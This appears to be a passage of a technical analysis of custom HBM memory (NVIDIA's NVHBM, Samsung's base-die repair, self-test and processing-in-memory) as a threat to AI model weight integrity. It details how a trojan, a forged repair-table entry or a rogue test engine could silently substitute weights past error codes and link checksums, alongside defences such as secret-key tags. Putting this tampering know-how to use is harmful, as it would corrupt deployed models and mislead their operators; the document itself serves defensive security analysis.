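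Many operators already have to trust TSMC, though, because it makes the GPU dies in the Nvidia hardware that runs their models. A trojan in the GPU die would have better access than one in the memory. The base die gives TSMC a second place to interfere, in a chip that a different customer designed and that the GPU's designer may never examine. Intel would be a new party to trust for an operator whose accelerators all come from TSMC.

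Splitting the work also allows a check that was not possible with HBM3E. SK hynix can cut open some of the dies it gets back from TSMC and compare them with the layout it sent, which gives TSMC a reason to be careful. TSMC is much less able to check SK hynix. It sees every shape in the layout, but it would have to work out what each circuit does to notice one that SK hynix should not have included.

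## NVIDIA's NVHBM and the memory controller inside the stack

In standard HBM4, the memory controller stays on the accelerator. On 26 August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a custom HBM design that puts NVIDIA's own memory controller in the base die. NVIDIA is offering it to other accelerator designers through NVLink Fusion, a programme for connecting their chips to NVIDIA's racks. It also plans to use the same technology in its future GPUs.

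In standard HBM, the base die cannot alter the controller's error check. The move matters for weight integrity because that check may now run on the base die itself, though NVIDIA has not said whether it does.

### A private link in place of the JEDEC bus

The drawback of a common JEDEC interface is that it needs a very wide bus with slow individual wires, according to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026). That bus carries DRAM commands and data between the controller and the stack. Once the controller is in the base die, this traffic stays inside the stack. The accelerator then only sends requests and receives replies, over a narrower serial link that NVIDIA designed.

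NVIDIA has not published the number of wires or their speed, but a rough estimate is possible. A link with n wires, each running at speed f, has a bandwidth of

B = n f

A standard HBM4E stack with 2,048 data wires at 12 gigabits per second delivers about 3 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA promises up to 30% more from NVHBM. If NVHBM has a third as many wires, each must run at about 47 gigabits per second (12 × 1.3 × 3) to reach that maximum. The one-third figure is a guess based on NVIDIA's claim that the interface takes up 67% less area, a reduction Counterpoint Research connects to the lower pin count. Links this fast normally carry their own checksum because bit errors become more common as signals speed up.

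Marvell (2024), which designs custom accelerators for cloud companies, announced a similar architecture before NVHBM, in December 2024, and named Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as collaborators. Its design also replaces the standard interface with a faster serial one and moves "HBM support logic" onto the base die. That phrase could mean less than the whole controller, although an article by Marvell mentions customising the controller in the base die. Counterpoint Research treats the two architectures as the same and thinks NVIDIA's advantage is having a named customer and a rack standard to attach the memory to.

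| | NVIDIA, August 2026 | Marvell, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandwidth per stack | up to 30% more | no figure |
| Power | up to 15% less for the HBM | up to 70% less for the interface |
| Interface area | up to 67% less | no figure |
| Area freed for computing | up to 25% | up to 25% |
| Stacks per accelerator | no figure | up to 33% more |

The two power figures could describe the same saving, if the interface used about a fifth of the HBM's power.

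NVIDIA's figures are hard to verify. They compare NVHBM with standard HBM4E, which memory makers were still sampling at the time of the announcement. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (2026) states that NVIDIA measured against HBM4E samples. However, neither of NVIDIA's two posts describes a measurement, and Counterpoint Research notes that the company has disclosed no baseline. NVIDIA's technical post also gives the freed area as 25% in one place and 30% in another.

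The interface alone probably can't account for either value. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of 15 mm² for an HBM4E PHY on the accelerator. Saving two-thirds of that area on each of eight stacks would free 80 mm², about a tenth of a large 800 mm² chip. The rest would have to come from the controllers and other support circuits, or from a more favourable baseline for comparison.

Custom HBM can leave the memory controller in the accelerator. According to Tom's Hardware, the memory-interface company Rambus has proposed a simpler option that keeps the standard HBM4E interface and adds logic or caches to the base die. The accelerator's controller and its error code would then work as before. TSMC's 3 nm version of custom HBM4E has room for both a controller and a private link, with ordinary HBM4E core dies on top. NVHBM follows this pattern, and *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026)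 therefore describes it as a managed form of custom HBM.

The first company to work with NVHBM is Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design subsidiary. Counterpoint Research expects it to start with Trainium4, Amazon's upcoming accelerator. However, TechRadar notes that NVIDIA has linked Trainium4 only to NVLink Fusion and has not said which chip will use the memory. Amazon is also tentative, writing that the technology "would give Trainium access" to faster memory. NVIDIA has not said which of its own GPUs will use it first either. The design could also spread through MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company that adopted NVLink Fusion five days after the announcement and will offer it to its accelerator customers.

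### Who designs, fabricates and sells the base die

Published accounts seem to differ on who makes the NVHBM base die. In August, Counterpoint Research wrote that the three big memory makers would manufacture it to a single NVIDIA design. In October, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that NVIDIA had asked all three to use TSMC's process, and that Samsung had agreed to use the 3 nm version. That report relies on unnamed industry sources, and Business Standard carries the Reuters summary of it in *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026).

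The accounts fit together if the memory makers supply the finished stack and buy the base die from TSMC. SK hynix already does this for standard HBM4 and is still considered that product's maker. According to the October report, which is plausible but unconfirmed, the arrangement would extend to Samsung and, a generation later than SK hynix, to Micron. Samsung declined to comment on the report, according to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A month earlier, the Korean outlet iNews24 had described TSMC's process as an option for Samsung's custom HBM, with no contract settled (권 (2026), in *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계*).

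Samsung reportedly plans to keep its own foundry for standard HBM and other customers' custom designs. It is also assessing whether that foundry could make NVHBM base dies if demand exceeds TSMC's capacity. Making them there would require a second layout.

According to the Taiwanese press commentary *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2* (陳, 2026), SK hynix's NVHBM stacks follow the same route as its standard HBM4, from TSMC to SK hynix and back to TSMC for packaging.

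It is less clear who designs what. According to Counterpoint Research, NVIDIA designs the whole layer, including the controller, the interface and the link protocol, and the memory makers build to order. NVIDIA's technical post describes the base die as "designed and validated with leading memory vendors", which suggests a larger role for them. A TrendForce analyst told Yicai that memory makers and chip designers will design custom base dies together. Another iNews24 article, *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'* (박, 2026), quotes Yoon Ji-won, a researcher at the Korean university KAIST, who thinks the memory makers still lead most of the work while chip designers make requests.

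The memory makers probably design at least the circuits that connect to their own core dies, because each maker's DRAM is different. If so, a trojan could be in either company's part of the design. Somebody also has to merge the parts into one layout for TSMC, but who does this has not been published. Yoon advises memory makers to separate the area for a customer's circuits clearly from the area they design themselves. The advice is commercial, but the separation would also help an inspector identify who designed a suspicious circuit.

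| | SK hynix's standard HBM4 | NVHBM with SK hynix core dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designs the controller | The accelerator's designer or a supplier | NVIDIA |
| Designs the rest of the base die | SK hynix | NVIDIA, probably with SK hynix |
| Fabricates the base die | TSMC, 12 nm | TSMC, 3 nm, according to press reports |
| Stacks and tests | SK hynix | SK hynix |
| Buys the stacks | NVIDIA and other accelerator designers | NVIDIA and NVLink Fusion customers |
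| Holds the reference layout | SK hynix | NVIDIA for the controller, unclear for the whole die |

Operators of NVIDIA GPUs would still rely on a memory controller designed by NVIDIA. Amazon would have to trust a new party, and a competitor, because NVIDIA would design a circuit that handles every weight a Trainium chip reads from HBM. This resembles the threat that Zhao and colleagues studied in 2019, in which a company sells accelerator makers a memory controller containing a trojan. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA would do this, and it would have a great deal to lose, but an intruder or a dishonest employee with access to its design files would risk less.

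Customers may later gain influence over more of the memory. Since August 2026, SK hynix's American subsidiary has been recruiting engineers to design logic dies for 3D-stacked DRAM with US customers, according to 권. In September, SK hynix presented a plan to separate DRAM cells from their support circuits and make each on a process that suits it. The simulated trojans in *TrappeD* misused those support circuits.

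### A read, step by step

Guides to older HBM controllers show which functions move into the stack. AMD's documentation for an HBM controller lists address mapping, request reordering, an optional error-correcting code and a background scan that repairs errors in stored data. Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2) Interface FPGA IP User Guide* describes how a controller reads a block, corrects it and writes it back. So a controller can legitimately change memory contents without a request from the running program.

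NVIDIA has not published the read path of NVHBM, but it probably looks like this:

1. The accelerator sends a read request with an address over the private link.
2. The controller in the base die translates the address and schedules the commands to a core die.
3. The core die returns the data and their check bits through the TSVs.
4. The controller checks the block against its error code, corrects small errors and discards the check bits.
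5. The link's transmitter computes a checksum over the data and sends both to the accelerator.
6. The accelerator verifies the checksum and passes the weight on to the multiplier.

Step 4 is the most uncertain. NVIDIA could have the accelerator compute the check bits when it writes a block and verify them when it reads the block back, so that the base die only stores them. This would preserve the protection that standard HBM has. But the two bytes of check bits per 32-byte block would add about 6% to the traffic on the link, and the correction circuits would take up accelerator area that NVIDIA wants to free. These drawbacks make it more likely that the error-correcting code ends up in the base die.

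Other checks would also move into the stack. Synopsys' *Next Gen Memory Tech for Graphics, Networking & HPC* lists parity checks on row and column commands among the features of standard HBM. Parity can reveal commands corrupted on the wires between the accelerator and the stack. In NVHBM, those commands begin and end inside the stack, so the accelerator has no part in checking them.

Neither of NVIDIA's posts mentions error checking, encryption or an end-to-end check by the accelerator, and the company appears to have published nothing further on the subject by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that such protection is missing, because both posts promote a product that customers cannot yet buy. The product surely has some form of error correction, since HBM would be unreliable without it.

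### What a link checksum would catch

Suppose the error code does end in the base die. Let W be the value the operator wrote, D the value the controller hands to the link's transmitter, and D′ the value that arrives at the accelerator. The transmitter sends D together with a checksum k(D). The accelerator receives D′ with some checksum k′ and accepts the data if

k(D′) = k′

A matching checksum is good evidence that D′ = D, but weight integrity requires D′ = W, and the checksum doesn't test whether D = W. If a trojan in the controller replaces W with another value, the transmitter computes a valid checksum for the wrong value.

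The next table compares this arrangement with standard HBM, where the accelerator checks the error code itself. The changes attributed to a trojan happen before the transmitter computes the checksum.

| Change to the data | Does the accelerator's error code catch it in standard HBM? | Does the link checksum catch it in NVHBM? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random error on the wires to the accelerator | Almost always | Almost always |
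| Random fault in a core die or TSV | Almost always | No, but the controller's own code should |
| Trojan alters the data and leaves the check bits alone | Almost always | No |
| Trojan alters the data and check bits to match | No | No |
| Trojan returns a valid block from the wrong address | Only if the code also covers the address | No |
| Trojan returns an outdated block from the right address | No | No |

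The third row shows the accelerator's main loss. With sixteen check bits, a trojan in a standard base die that altered blocks blindly would cause about 65,000 error reports for every change that went undetected. The operator would replace the stack long before the trojan did much harm. In NVHBM, the same crude circuit could corrupt weights without causing any error reports.

A more capable attacker gains less from NVHBM, because a trojan in a standard base die can already make the check bits match. But to work with every accelerator, that trojan would need to know each one's error code, which it would not need with NVHBM.

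### More time and more storage for a trojan

Moving the controller into the stack also gives a trojan more time to act, which may matter more to a skilled attacker. In standard HBM, data appear a fixed number of clock cycles after the READ command, and the accelerator's controller relies on this timing. A trojan in the base die therefore has to alter a block as it passes, with almost no delay. In NVHBM, the accelerator cannot predict exactly when a reply will arrive, because the controller in the stack may be serving other requests or refreshing a row. A delay of 20 nanoseconds would probably pass for ordinary queueing, and it would give a trojan running at 2 GHz 40 clock cycles to alter the data.

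A trojan in the controller could also issue its own reads and writes. This is difficult from a standard base die because the accelerator's controller tracks which row is open in each bank. If the base die opened a different row, the accelerator's next READ could return the wrong data. The NVHBM controller schedules memory accesses itself, so a trojan inside it could fit extra ones into the gaps.

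This undermines the earlier estimate that replacement weights for a large model would fill an entire 12 nm base die. That estimate assumed that the trojan had to hold the values in its own circuitry. The 48 million two-byte weights in the example take up 96 megabytes, or 0.15% of a 64-gigabyte stack. A trojan that could use the DRAM would need very little storage on the base die. The attacker would still have to get the values into the stack and keep them in a region that the accelerator's software never overwrote.

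Finding the right weights to replace would remain hard, because the controller has no more information than a standard base die about which layer an address belongs to. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, describes spreading a model's weights over as many as 72 GPUs. With 72 GPUs and eight stacks per GPU, each controller would handle about one weight in 576. The HBM also holds the KV cache, which stores context for each active request. A trojan could perhaps distinguish the weights from the cache, because only the cache changes constantly, but it would still have no information about what any given weight does.

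### The case for greater safety

NVHBM could nevertheless protect operators better against a dishonest memory maker. If NVIDIA designs most of the NVHBM base die and TSMC fabricates it, the memory maker controls much less of the circuitry than in standard HBM4. It cannot practically add transistors to a finished 3 nm die. It could substitute a different die, but only if a foundry made that die on a comparable process. It could still tamper with the core dies, any blocks it contributes to the base die's layout, and any settings it can change during stacking and testing.

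NVIDIA could also check the memory makers' products because, unlike the buyer of a standard base die, it has the controller's layout and could compare it with samples from every supplier. NVIDIA intends several memory makers to offer one standard implementation, so the controllers should also match each other, at least where the same foundry made them. The circuits around the controller may differ between suppliers, and NVIDIA could check those only if it also had their layouts.

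These benefits depend on the operator. An operator of NVIDIA GPUs already trusts NVIDIA and TSMC, so moving work to them from a memory maker does not require it to trust another company. Amazon would gain some protection from the memory makers but would have to depend on NVIDIA, and it might not receive the reference layout.

A common design also concentrates the risk, because a trojan in NVIDIA's controller design could reach stacks from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, and through them both NVIDIA's GPUs and other companies' accelerators. The three memory makers design their standard base dies separately, so a trojan in one company's layout doesn't affect the other two, and a cautious operator can buy from more than one.

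Accelerator designers could reduce their dependence on the base die by authenticating the data themselves. The accelerator would compute a short tag for each block using a secret key that never leaves the chip, store the tag with the block, and verify it on every read. A trojan in the base die could not make a valid tag for altered weights, even if it controlled the error code and the link checksum. The tags would use some of the bandwidth and chip area that NVHBM is supposed to free. But Annapurna Labs, which designs its own accelerators, could store the tags as ordinary data without support from NVIDIA or a memory maker.

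## Samsung's plans for repair, self-test and computation in the base die

Samsung also wants to move the memory controller into the base die and plans to use the remaining space for other functions. At the chip-design conference Hot Chips in August 2026, it presented a custom base die that would also repair faulty memory cells, test the stack, monitor its own condition, connect to extra memory chips and do some of the accelerator's arithmetic.

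Several of these functions can change the data that reaches the accelerator even when they work as designed, so an attacker who gained control of them might not need a trojan.

### How memory repair works

DRAM chips, including older HBM, can already replace a failing row with a spare. *RAMPART* (2023), a proposal for making server memory more reliable, notes that chips do this by remapping the row's address and that many still have a substantial number of spare rows.

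Repair can continue after a chip goes into service. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, the company's GPUs since the Ampere generation support up to 512 row replacements, which last for the life of the GPU. Unlike the method in older GPUs, which took the faulty region out of use, row remapping leaves no gap in the addresses available to software.

Samsung's scheme would put SRAM replacement cells in the base die. ServeTheHome reports that a circuit there decodes the addresses of failed cells and redirects them to the SRAM. The scheme can replace small pieces of memory, and all channels share the same pool of SRAM, so a channel with many faults can use more than an equal share.

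The logic of a read is simple. Let M(a) be the value in the core die at address a, let T(a) be the SRAM slot that the repair table lists for a, and let S(n) be the value in slot n. The accelerator receives

R(a) = S(T(a)) if the table has an entry for a, and

R(a) = M(a) otherwise.

Writes must follow the same rule, or a repaired address would not return what the operator last wrote to it.

### How a repair entry could substitute a weight

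The addresses and weights in this example are invented.

| Address | Operator wrote | Core die holds | Table entry | SRAM slot holds | Accelerator receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000, healthy | 0.82 | 0.82 | none | – | 0.82 |
| 2000, faulty | 0.47 | unreliable value | slot 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3000, healthy | 0.15 | 0.15 | slot 8 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The circuit handles addresses 2000 and 3000 in the same way. The entry for 3000 differs only in that it redirects access from a healthy cell to a slot holding a value the operator never wrote. If the attacker has also stored matching check bits, the accelerator receives an ordinary reply.

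The attacker has to add the false entry after the operator loads the model, or write to the SRAM by some route other than a normal write. If the entry for address 3000 were already there during loading, the table would redirect both the operator's write and later reads to slot 8, and the reads would correctly return 0.15. NVIDIA's row remapping takes effect only after a GPU reset, when an operator would normally reload the weights, which makes this attack harder. Samsung does not appear to have published when its table can change.

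A false entry also has no trigger, so it returns the same wrong value on every read. An operator who read the weights back and hashed them would notice, unless the attacker removed the entry during the check. The secret-key tags that an accelerator designer could add to NVHBM would also work against a false entry.

Samsung has not published the size of the SRAM either. At the density assumed earlier for TSMC's N5 process, one square millimetre would hold about 1.6 megabytes. Each 32-byte block must be stored with its two bytes of check bits and its address, which takes 31 bits in a 64-gigabyte stack. One square millimetre would therefore hold about 42,000 blocks, or 680,000 weights. This is far fewer than the 48 million replacement weights in the scaled-up version of Warnecke and colleagues' attack, but the 30 in the original attack would fit easily.

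### Self-test engines and pattern generators

A self-test engine writes a known pattern to memory, reads it back and reports any mismatch. Samsung's standard HBM4 already has a programmable one, and Ahmad and colleagues report that engineers can use it even after the stack is packaged with the accelerator. For custom HBM, Samsung plans to add pattern generators and an on-chip version of factory test equipment.

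An engine that can issue every row and column command can presumably overwrite any cell. An attacker who could choose the engine's patterns could use it to replace a weight and its check bits in the core die. Unlike a false repair entry, this changes the stored copy, so the wrong value remains until the operator reloads the weights. As with a trojan's own reads and writes, this would be easier to do while a model is running if the controller were in the base die.

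More than one company may supply such engines. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?*, an article that promotes Synopsys products, recommends that the accelerator's designer add a programmable engine to the base die alongside the memory maker's fixed one. The programmable engine would locate a fault by bank, row and column, and might also repair it in the field.

Some test functions already return data from somewhere other than the addressed cell. An early version of JEDEC's HBM standard, 235A, includes a loopback mode for testing the wires between accelerator and stack. In this mode, all reads and writes go to a test register, and the stack ignores column addresses. The mode cannot single out chosen weights to replace, because it redirects every read on the channel, but it shows that redirecting reads is a normal part of HBM's design.

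### Who can write to tables and test settings

The accelerator's memory controller can change the stack's settings by writing to its mode registers. In JEDEC's early standard, one bit in these registers turns on a test mode whose behaviour each memory maker defines.

A separate test port also gives access to the HBM stack. According to Cadence, a design-software company, the port can be used for "soft" and "hard" repairs to the wires between the stack and the accelerator. Hard repairs are normally permanent. HBM also has a direct-access port, which lets the memory maker test and diagnose the cells even after package assembly, according to Synopsys. Access to these ports in a finished server presumably depends on how the accelerator and circuit board connect them.

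Service staff may also have access. NVIDIA describes a repair for some Hopper GPUs in which diagnostics permanently turn off bad memory channels by programming fuses. These diagnostics run before a customer returns a faulty GPU.

Published protections for these routes are limited. JEDEC's early standard has a lockout bit for one pin of the direct-access port. The bit, once set, stays set until power is lost. The accelerator's firmware would have to set it again after every power-up, so the bit does not protect against an attacker who controls that firmware. *RESCUE* (2019), an overview of research on chip reliability and security, warns that test networks need protection against unwanted access because they reach inside circuits.

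ServeTheHome's account of the Samsung talk mentions no lock or authentication for the repair table. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a conference talk about performance could easily leave out such protection. A sensible design would accept only signed changes to the table, lock it before the operator loads any weights, and clear the unused slots.

It would also let the operator know what the table contains, which NVIDIA's experience suggests is feasible. Its Hopper repairs change the measurements used in attestation, a procedure in which a device proves the state of its hardware and firmware to a remote party. Older drivers rejected the repaired GPUs as illegitimate until NVIDIA issued an update. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* explains that on some newer Blackwell products, the system logs an event when it marks a memory channel for replacement. But both mechanisms cover whole channels,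 while Samsung's scheme would redirect much smaller pieces. If the base die itself reported the table's contents, an attacker who controlled the die could falsify the report.

### The difference between misuse and a trojan

Unlike a trojan, misuse of a repair table changes only the table's contents and leaves the circuitry unchanged. A laboratory that cut the die open and compared it with the reference layout would therefore find no differences.

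Evidence of misuse can also disappear. SRAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so an investigator who removed a suspicious stack would find an ordinary repair circuit with an empty table. Programmed fuses would remain, but they might look like a legitimate repair.

Misuse also widens the set of possible attackers. Inserting a trojan requires access to the chip's design or production, but someone could misuse a repair table years later with a stolen signing key, a service tool or control of the accelerator's firmware. Unlike an attacker at the factory, they could wait until the operator had loaded a particular model and then choose repair-table values for it.

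A foundry employee could add a trojan that bypasses the lock on the repair table and uses the legitimate repair circuit as its payload. Inspection could in principle reveal the trojan, but the inspector would have to find a change of perhaps a few gates.

Test modes that the memory maker designs are harder to classify. A hidden command for writing to the table would be in the reference layout, and its designers could call it a debugging aid. The early HBM standard explicitly allows a vendor-specific test mode, so a buyer could not treat the existence of one as suspicious in itself.

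### Sensors and links to external memory

Samsung plans to put sensors for temperature, voltage, manufacturing variation and ageing in the base die to report on its condition while it runs. The readings don't contain weights, so false readings would mainly affect availability. In JEDEC's early standard, a register write can switch on the pin that signals dangerous overheating, which might make a healthy accelerator shut down. A false report that a hot stack was cool could lead to memory errors, but these would be random and the error code would catch most of them.

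Sensors are more useful as a trigger for a trojan. A circuit triggered by signs of ageing could stay inactive through every test on a new stack and then activate after months in a data centre.

The base die's outer edge could also connect to external memory through interfaces and controllers on the die. Samsung wants the extra capacity mainly for the KV cache. According to its figures, context windows (the most text a model can take into account at once) are growing about 30-fold a year. In normal operation, the base die would send each request to either the core dies or the external chips.

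A compromised version could fetch data from the wrong place, and it would have far more room for substitute weights than the repair SRAM offers. A trojan in the controller could already store substitute weights in the stack's own DRAM, so the added storage makes little difference. The bigger change is that another supplier's chips would hold part of the model's data. If the wires to those chips ran outside the package, someone with physical access to the server could also tamper with them more easily than with HBM.

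### Processing elements

Processing elements are small arithmetic units. In the base die, they would do part of the accelerator's work and send back only the result. Samsung's HBM-PIM instead puts arithmetic units in the core dies.

A typical job would be to multiply 4,096 weights by 4,096 inputs and add up the products:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆x₄₀₉₆

To compute p itself, the accelerator would have to read 8,192 bytes of weights, whereas a processing element could return p in four bytes. The inputs still have to travel to the base die, but the processing element can reuse them for many rows of weights. SK hynix has a similar concept and claims a gain of up to 5.15 times in language-model performance (DIGITIMES, *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM*, 2026). Samsung names heat and limited area as the main obstacles.

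A malicious processing element could return any value for p, and most of the checks discussed so far would not apply. The accelerator never receives the weights used in the sum, so it cannot check their error code or verify a secret-key tag. Reading the weights back and hashing them would test the path to the accelerator, but not the separate path to the processing element. The accelerator could catch frequent errors by recomputing some of the sums, but it would probably miss rare ones, and recomputing every sum would cancel the saving.

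### What Samsung ships, and for whom

| Function | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Programmable self-test | Part of Samsung's HBM4 design; HBM4 is in mass production |
| Memory controller in the base die | In development for custom HBM |
| SRAM-based cell repair | Proposed, first phase of the roadmap |
| Sensors, on-chip test equipment, external memory, processing elements | Proposed, second phase |
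| Accelerator and core dies in one vertical stack (zHBM) | Proposed, third phase |

The functions in the last three rows do not appear to be in any announced product. iNews24 reports that Samsung shipped its first HBM4E samples in May 2026. Samsung plans to begin mass production in the first half of 2027, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (Kwon, 2026). HBM4E will come in standard and custom versions, but the first custom dies may not have everything on the roadmap.

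The third phase would remove the separate base die. In zHBM, the core dies would sit directly on the accelerator, which Samsung expects to give 230% more bandwidth than a standard HBM4E stack, according to TrendForce's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Much of the circuitry discussed here would presumably move to the accelerator's chip. Samsung also wants a shared design process for the memory and the accelerator, so the memory maker might still help design that circuitry.

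Meta may be among the first buyers of a customised die. In November 2026 the Korean outlet The Bell reported that Samsung was developing custom HBM4E for Meta's own AI chips, with Meta-specific functions in the base die. Samsung would make the die on its own 2 nm process, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Developing Custom HBM4E for Meta, Plans 2nm Base Die Production*. The report does not identify the functions, but says that early custom dies should contain memory controllers and die-to-die interfaces. TSMC would make NVIDIA's custom dies, according to Shaik (2026) in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*.

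Earlier press coverage is a reason for caution. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Starts Developing Custom HBM4 for Big CSPs* (2024) relayed a claim that Samsung was designing custom HBM4 for Microsoft and Meta, but Samsung does not appear to have announced one since. Samsung does still seem to be investing in custom HBM. TrendForce also relays a report that it has a separate team for custom designs and has added 250 engineers for projects aimed at Google, Meta and NVIDIA.

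Custom dies would make it easier to target a particular company. Samsung can sell a standard stack to many customers, so a trojan in its base die would spread widely, and any of those customers might discover it. A die designed for Meta would go only to Meta, so an attacker at the memory maker or foundry would know whose models the stack would hold, and no other buyer could examine a copy.

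## Samsung's HBM-PIM and computation beside the stored weights

In 2021 Samsung presented HBM-PIM, a functioning memory stack with small arithmetic units in its core dies, next to the cells that hold the weights. The units multiply weights by inputs inside the memory, and the accelerator receives only the results.

Computing beside the stored weights saves time and energy because the weights don't have to move to the accelerator. It also means the accelerator cannot check the weights, as with processing elements in the base die.

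### Where the arithmetic units sit

Samsung based its PIM stack, Aquabolt-XL, on Aquabolt, an HBM2 product with eight core dies on a base die. It replaced the bottom four core dies with new ones and left the rest of the stack unchanged, according to *Samsung Demos In-Memory Processing* (Wheeler, 2021). *AME-PIM* (Venieri, Park and colleagues, 2026), which has two Samsung co-authors, describes the new dies in detail.

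Each arithmetic unit sits between two banks, at the point where data leave the cells, and can use either bank but not both at once. It has 16 lanes, each with a multiplier and an adder for FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format. A bank outputs 256 bits per read, or 16 FP16 numbers, so the unit can process a whole block of weights at a time. It also has data registers and room for a 32-instruction program.

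The Tom's Hardware article *Samsung's New HBM2 Memory Has 1.2 TFLOPS of Embedded Processing Power* describes one processing unit per bank. But its figure of 32 units per die supports Venieri and colleagues, whose count of 64 banks per die works out to one unit for every two banks.

Four dies with 32 units each make 128 units per stack. At 300 MHz, and counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, their peak speed is

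128 × 16 × 2 × 300 million ≈ 1.2 trillion operations per second

Each multiply-add uses one two-byte weight, so the units can take in 1.2 terabytes of weights per second. The stack's 1,024 data wires, at 2.4 gigabits per second each, can deliver only 0.3 terabytes per second to an accelerator. Samsung's claim of four times the bandwidth comes from this difference. A GPU can calculate much faster than these units, but it often has to wait for weights.

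The units take up so much space that a die containing them stores 4 gigabits instead of 8, which reduces the stack's capacity from 8 to 6 gigabytes.

### How the accelerator runs a calculation in the memory

Samsung wanted HBM-PIM to work with existing memory controllers, which can only send ordinary DRAM commands. The stack therefore responds to the same commands differently depending on its mode.

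1. In single-bank mode, the stack behaves like normal HBM. The accelerator loads the weights in this mode.
2. A fixed pattern of accesses to a reserved range of addresses switches the stack to all-bank mode. One command now reaches the same row and column in all 16 banks of a pseudo-channel.
3. The accelerator writes a short program, which goes to all of the pseudo-channel's units at once.
4. Another pattern switches to all-bank PIM mode. Each read or write command now makes every unit carry out its next instruction, and the command's address selects the weights.
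5. The units keep their results in registers or write them to the banks, from which the accelerator can fetch them.

The instructions cover addition, multiplication, combinations of the two, data movement and simple loops. A unit cannot compare two numbers or add its own 16 lanes together. The accelerator usually does that addition, although Venieri and colleagues found a data layout that avoids it.

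### Measured gains

Samsung's 2021 ISCA paper, *Hardware Architecture and Software Stack for PIM Based on Commercial DRAM Technology*, reports that HBM-PIM ran memory-bound neural network kernels 11.2 times as fast as ordinary HBM and whole applications 3.5 times as fast. The system as a whole was 3.2 times as energy-efficient, according to the abstract posted by Semiconductor Engineering. Four times the bandwidth cannot fully explain an 11.2-fold speedup, so the ordinary system was presumably not using all of its own bandwidth.

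Samsung later tested the memory on language models. *Samsung PIM/PNM for Transformer based AI* (Kim, Ro and colleagues, 2023) describes a cluster of 96 AMD MI100 GPUs with HBM-PIM. A single GPU with HBM-PIM ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 2.2 to 2.3 times as fast as one with normal HBM and was 1.8 to 2.2 times as energy-efficient.

These figures are plausible. On a comparable NVIDIA GPU, Samsung found that products of a matrix and a vector took up 82% of GPT-J's computing time. If PIM does that part four times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is

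1 / (0.18 + 0.82/4) ≈ 2.6

The measured gain is slightly lower, as one would expect in practice.

However, the advantage shrinks when a server handles many requests together. A GPU can read a weight once and use it for every request in the batch, while the PIM units must do a separate multiplication for each. With a fourfold bandwidth advantage, PIM and the GPU would perform about equally at a batch size of about four, and large services normally use much bigger batches. PIM could still help with mixture-of-experts models, which send different requests to different parts of the network. Samsung's larger cluster tests used such a model.

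### SK hynix's GDDR6-AiM

SK hynix took a similar approach with AiM, but used GDDR6, memory that sits in separate chips on a graphics card's circuit board. *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025) describes AiM as having a processing unit beside every memory bank. Each unit has sixteen 16-bit multipliers, an adder tree and circuits for activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between a network's layers. A two-kilobyte buffer can hold the input vector.

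The adder tree matters for checking because it adds up all 16 products, so AiM can return one finished sum, whereas an HBM-PIM unit leaves 16 partial sums. *Inclusive-PIM* (2023) reports that HBM-PIM is easier to program for other tasks and that AiM has a peak speed of about 1 trillion operations per second.

### What the companies sell in 2026

No large AI deployment appears to use PIM. The largest documented HBM-PIM installation, the 96-GPU cluster, was Samsung's own demonstration. *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024) repeats Samsung's statement that companies already use HBM-PIM, but they may only have been running trials. ServeTheHome (2026) reports that Samsung described the 2021 stack as a proof of concept in a timeline it showed at Hot Chips in August 2026. When Samsung presented its AI memory range that month, it listed HBM4E, HBM5 and a low-power PIM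 memory.

That low-power memory, LPDDR5X-PIM, is the closest to a mass-market product. Samsung introduced it in August 2026 as a version of LPDDR, the memory in phones and thin laptops, with a processing unit for every bank. In Samsung's test with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, it cut the time for a task from 12.3 seconds with ordinary LPDDR5X to 5.4 seconds and raised output from 27 to 81.3 tokens per second (Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*). The PIM version fits the same package and works with the same controllers as the ordinary one.

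Samsung's GAIA chipset for AI PCs could be the first to include processing-in-memory (PIM) and might enter mass production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026). If so, PIM will reach laptops before data centres.

SK hynix appears to have mixed views on PIM. *SK Hynix questions PIM as thermal, packaging limits constrain HBM* (Chiang, August 2026) reported that the company preferred to improve the connections between chips, while Samsung presented PIM as its main answer to HBM's bottlenecks. Three weeks later, SK hynix promoted PIM at a conference in California, where it showed its AiM chips, the AiMX accelerator card built from them, and a complete server (Kwon, 2026, *SK하이닉스, '연산하는 메모리'로 AI 병목 푼다…"S램보다 용량 300배"*). The two positions are compatible if the company's doubts are about heat inside an HBM stack, since AiM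 chips aren't stacked.

| | HBM-PIM | GDDR6-AiM | LPDDR5X-PIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Samsung | SK hynix | Samsung |
| Arithmetic units | One per two banks | One per bank | One per bank |
| Intended use | Data-centre accelerators | Accelerator cards and servers | Phones and PCs |
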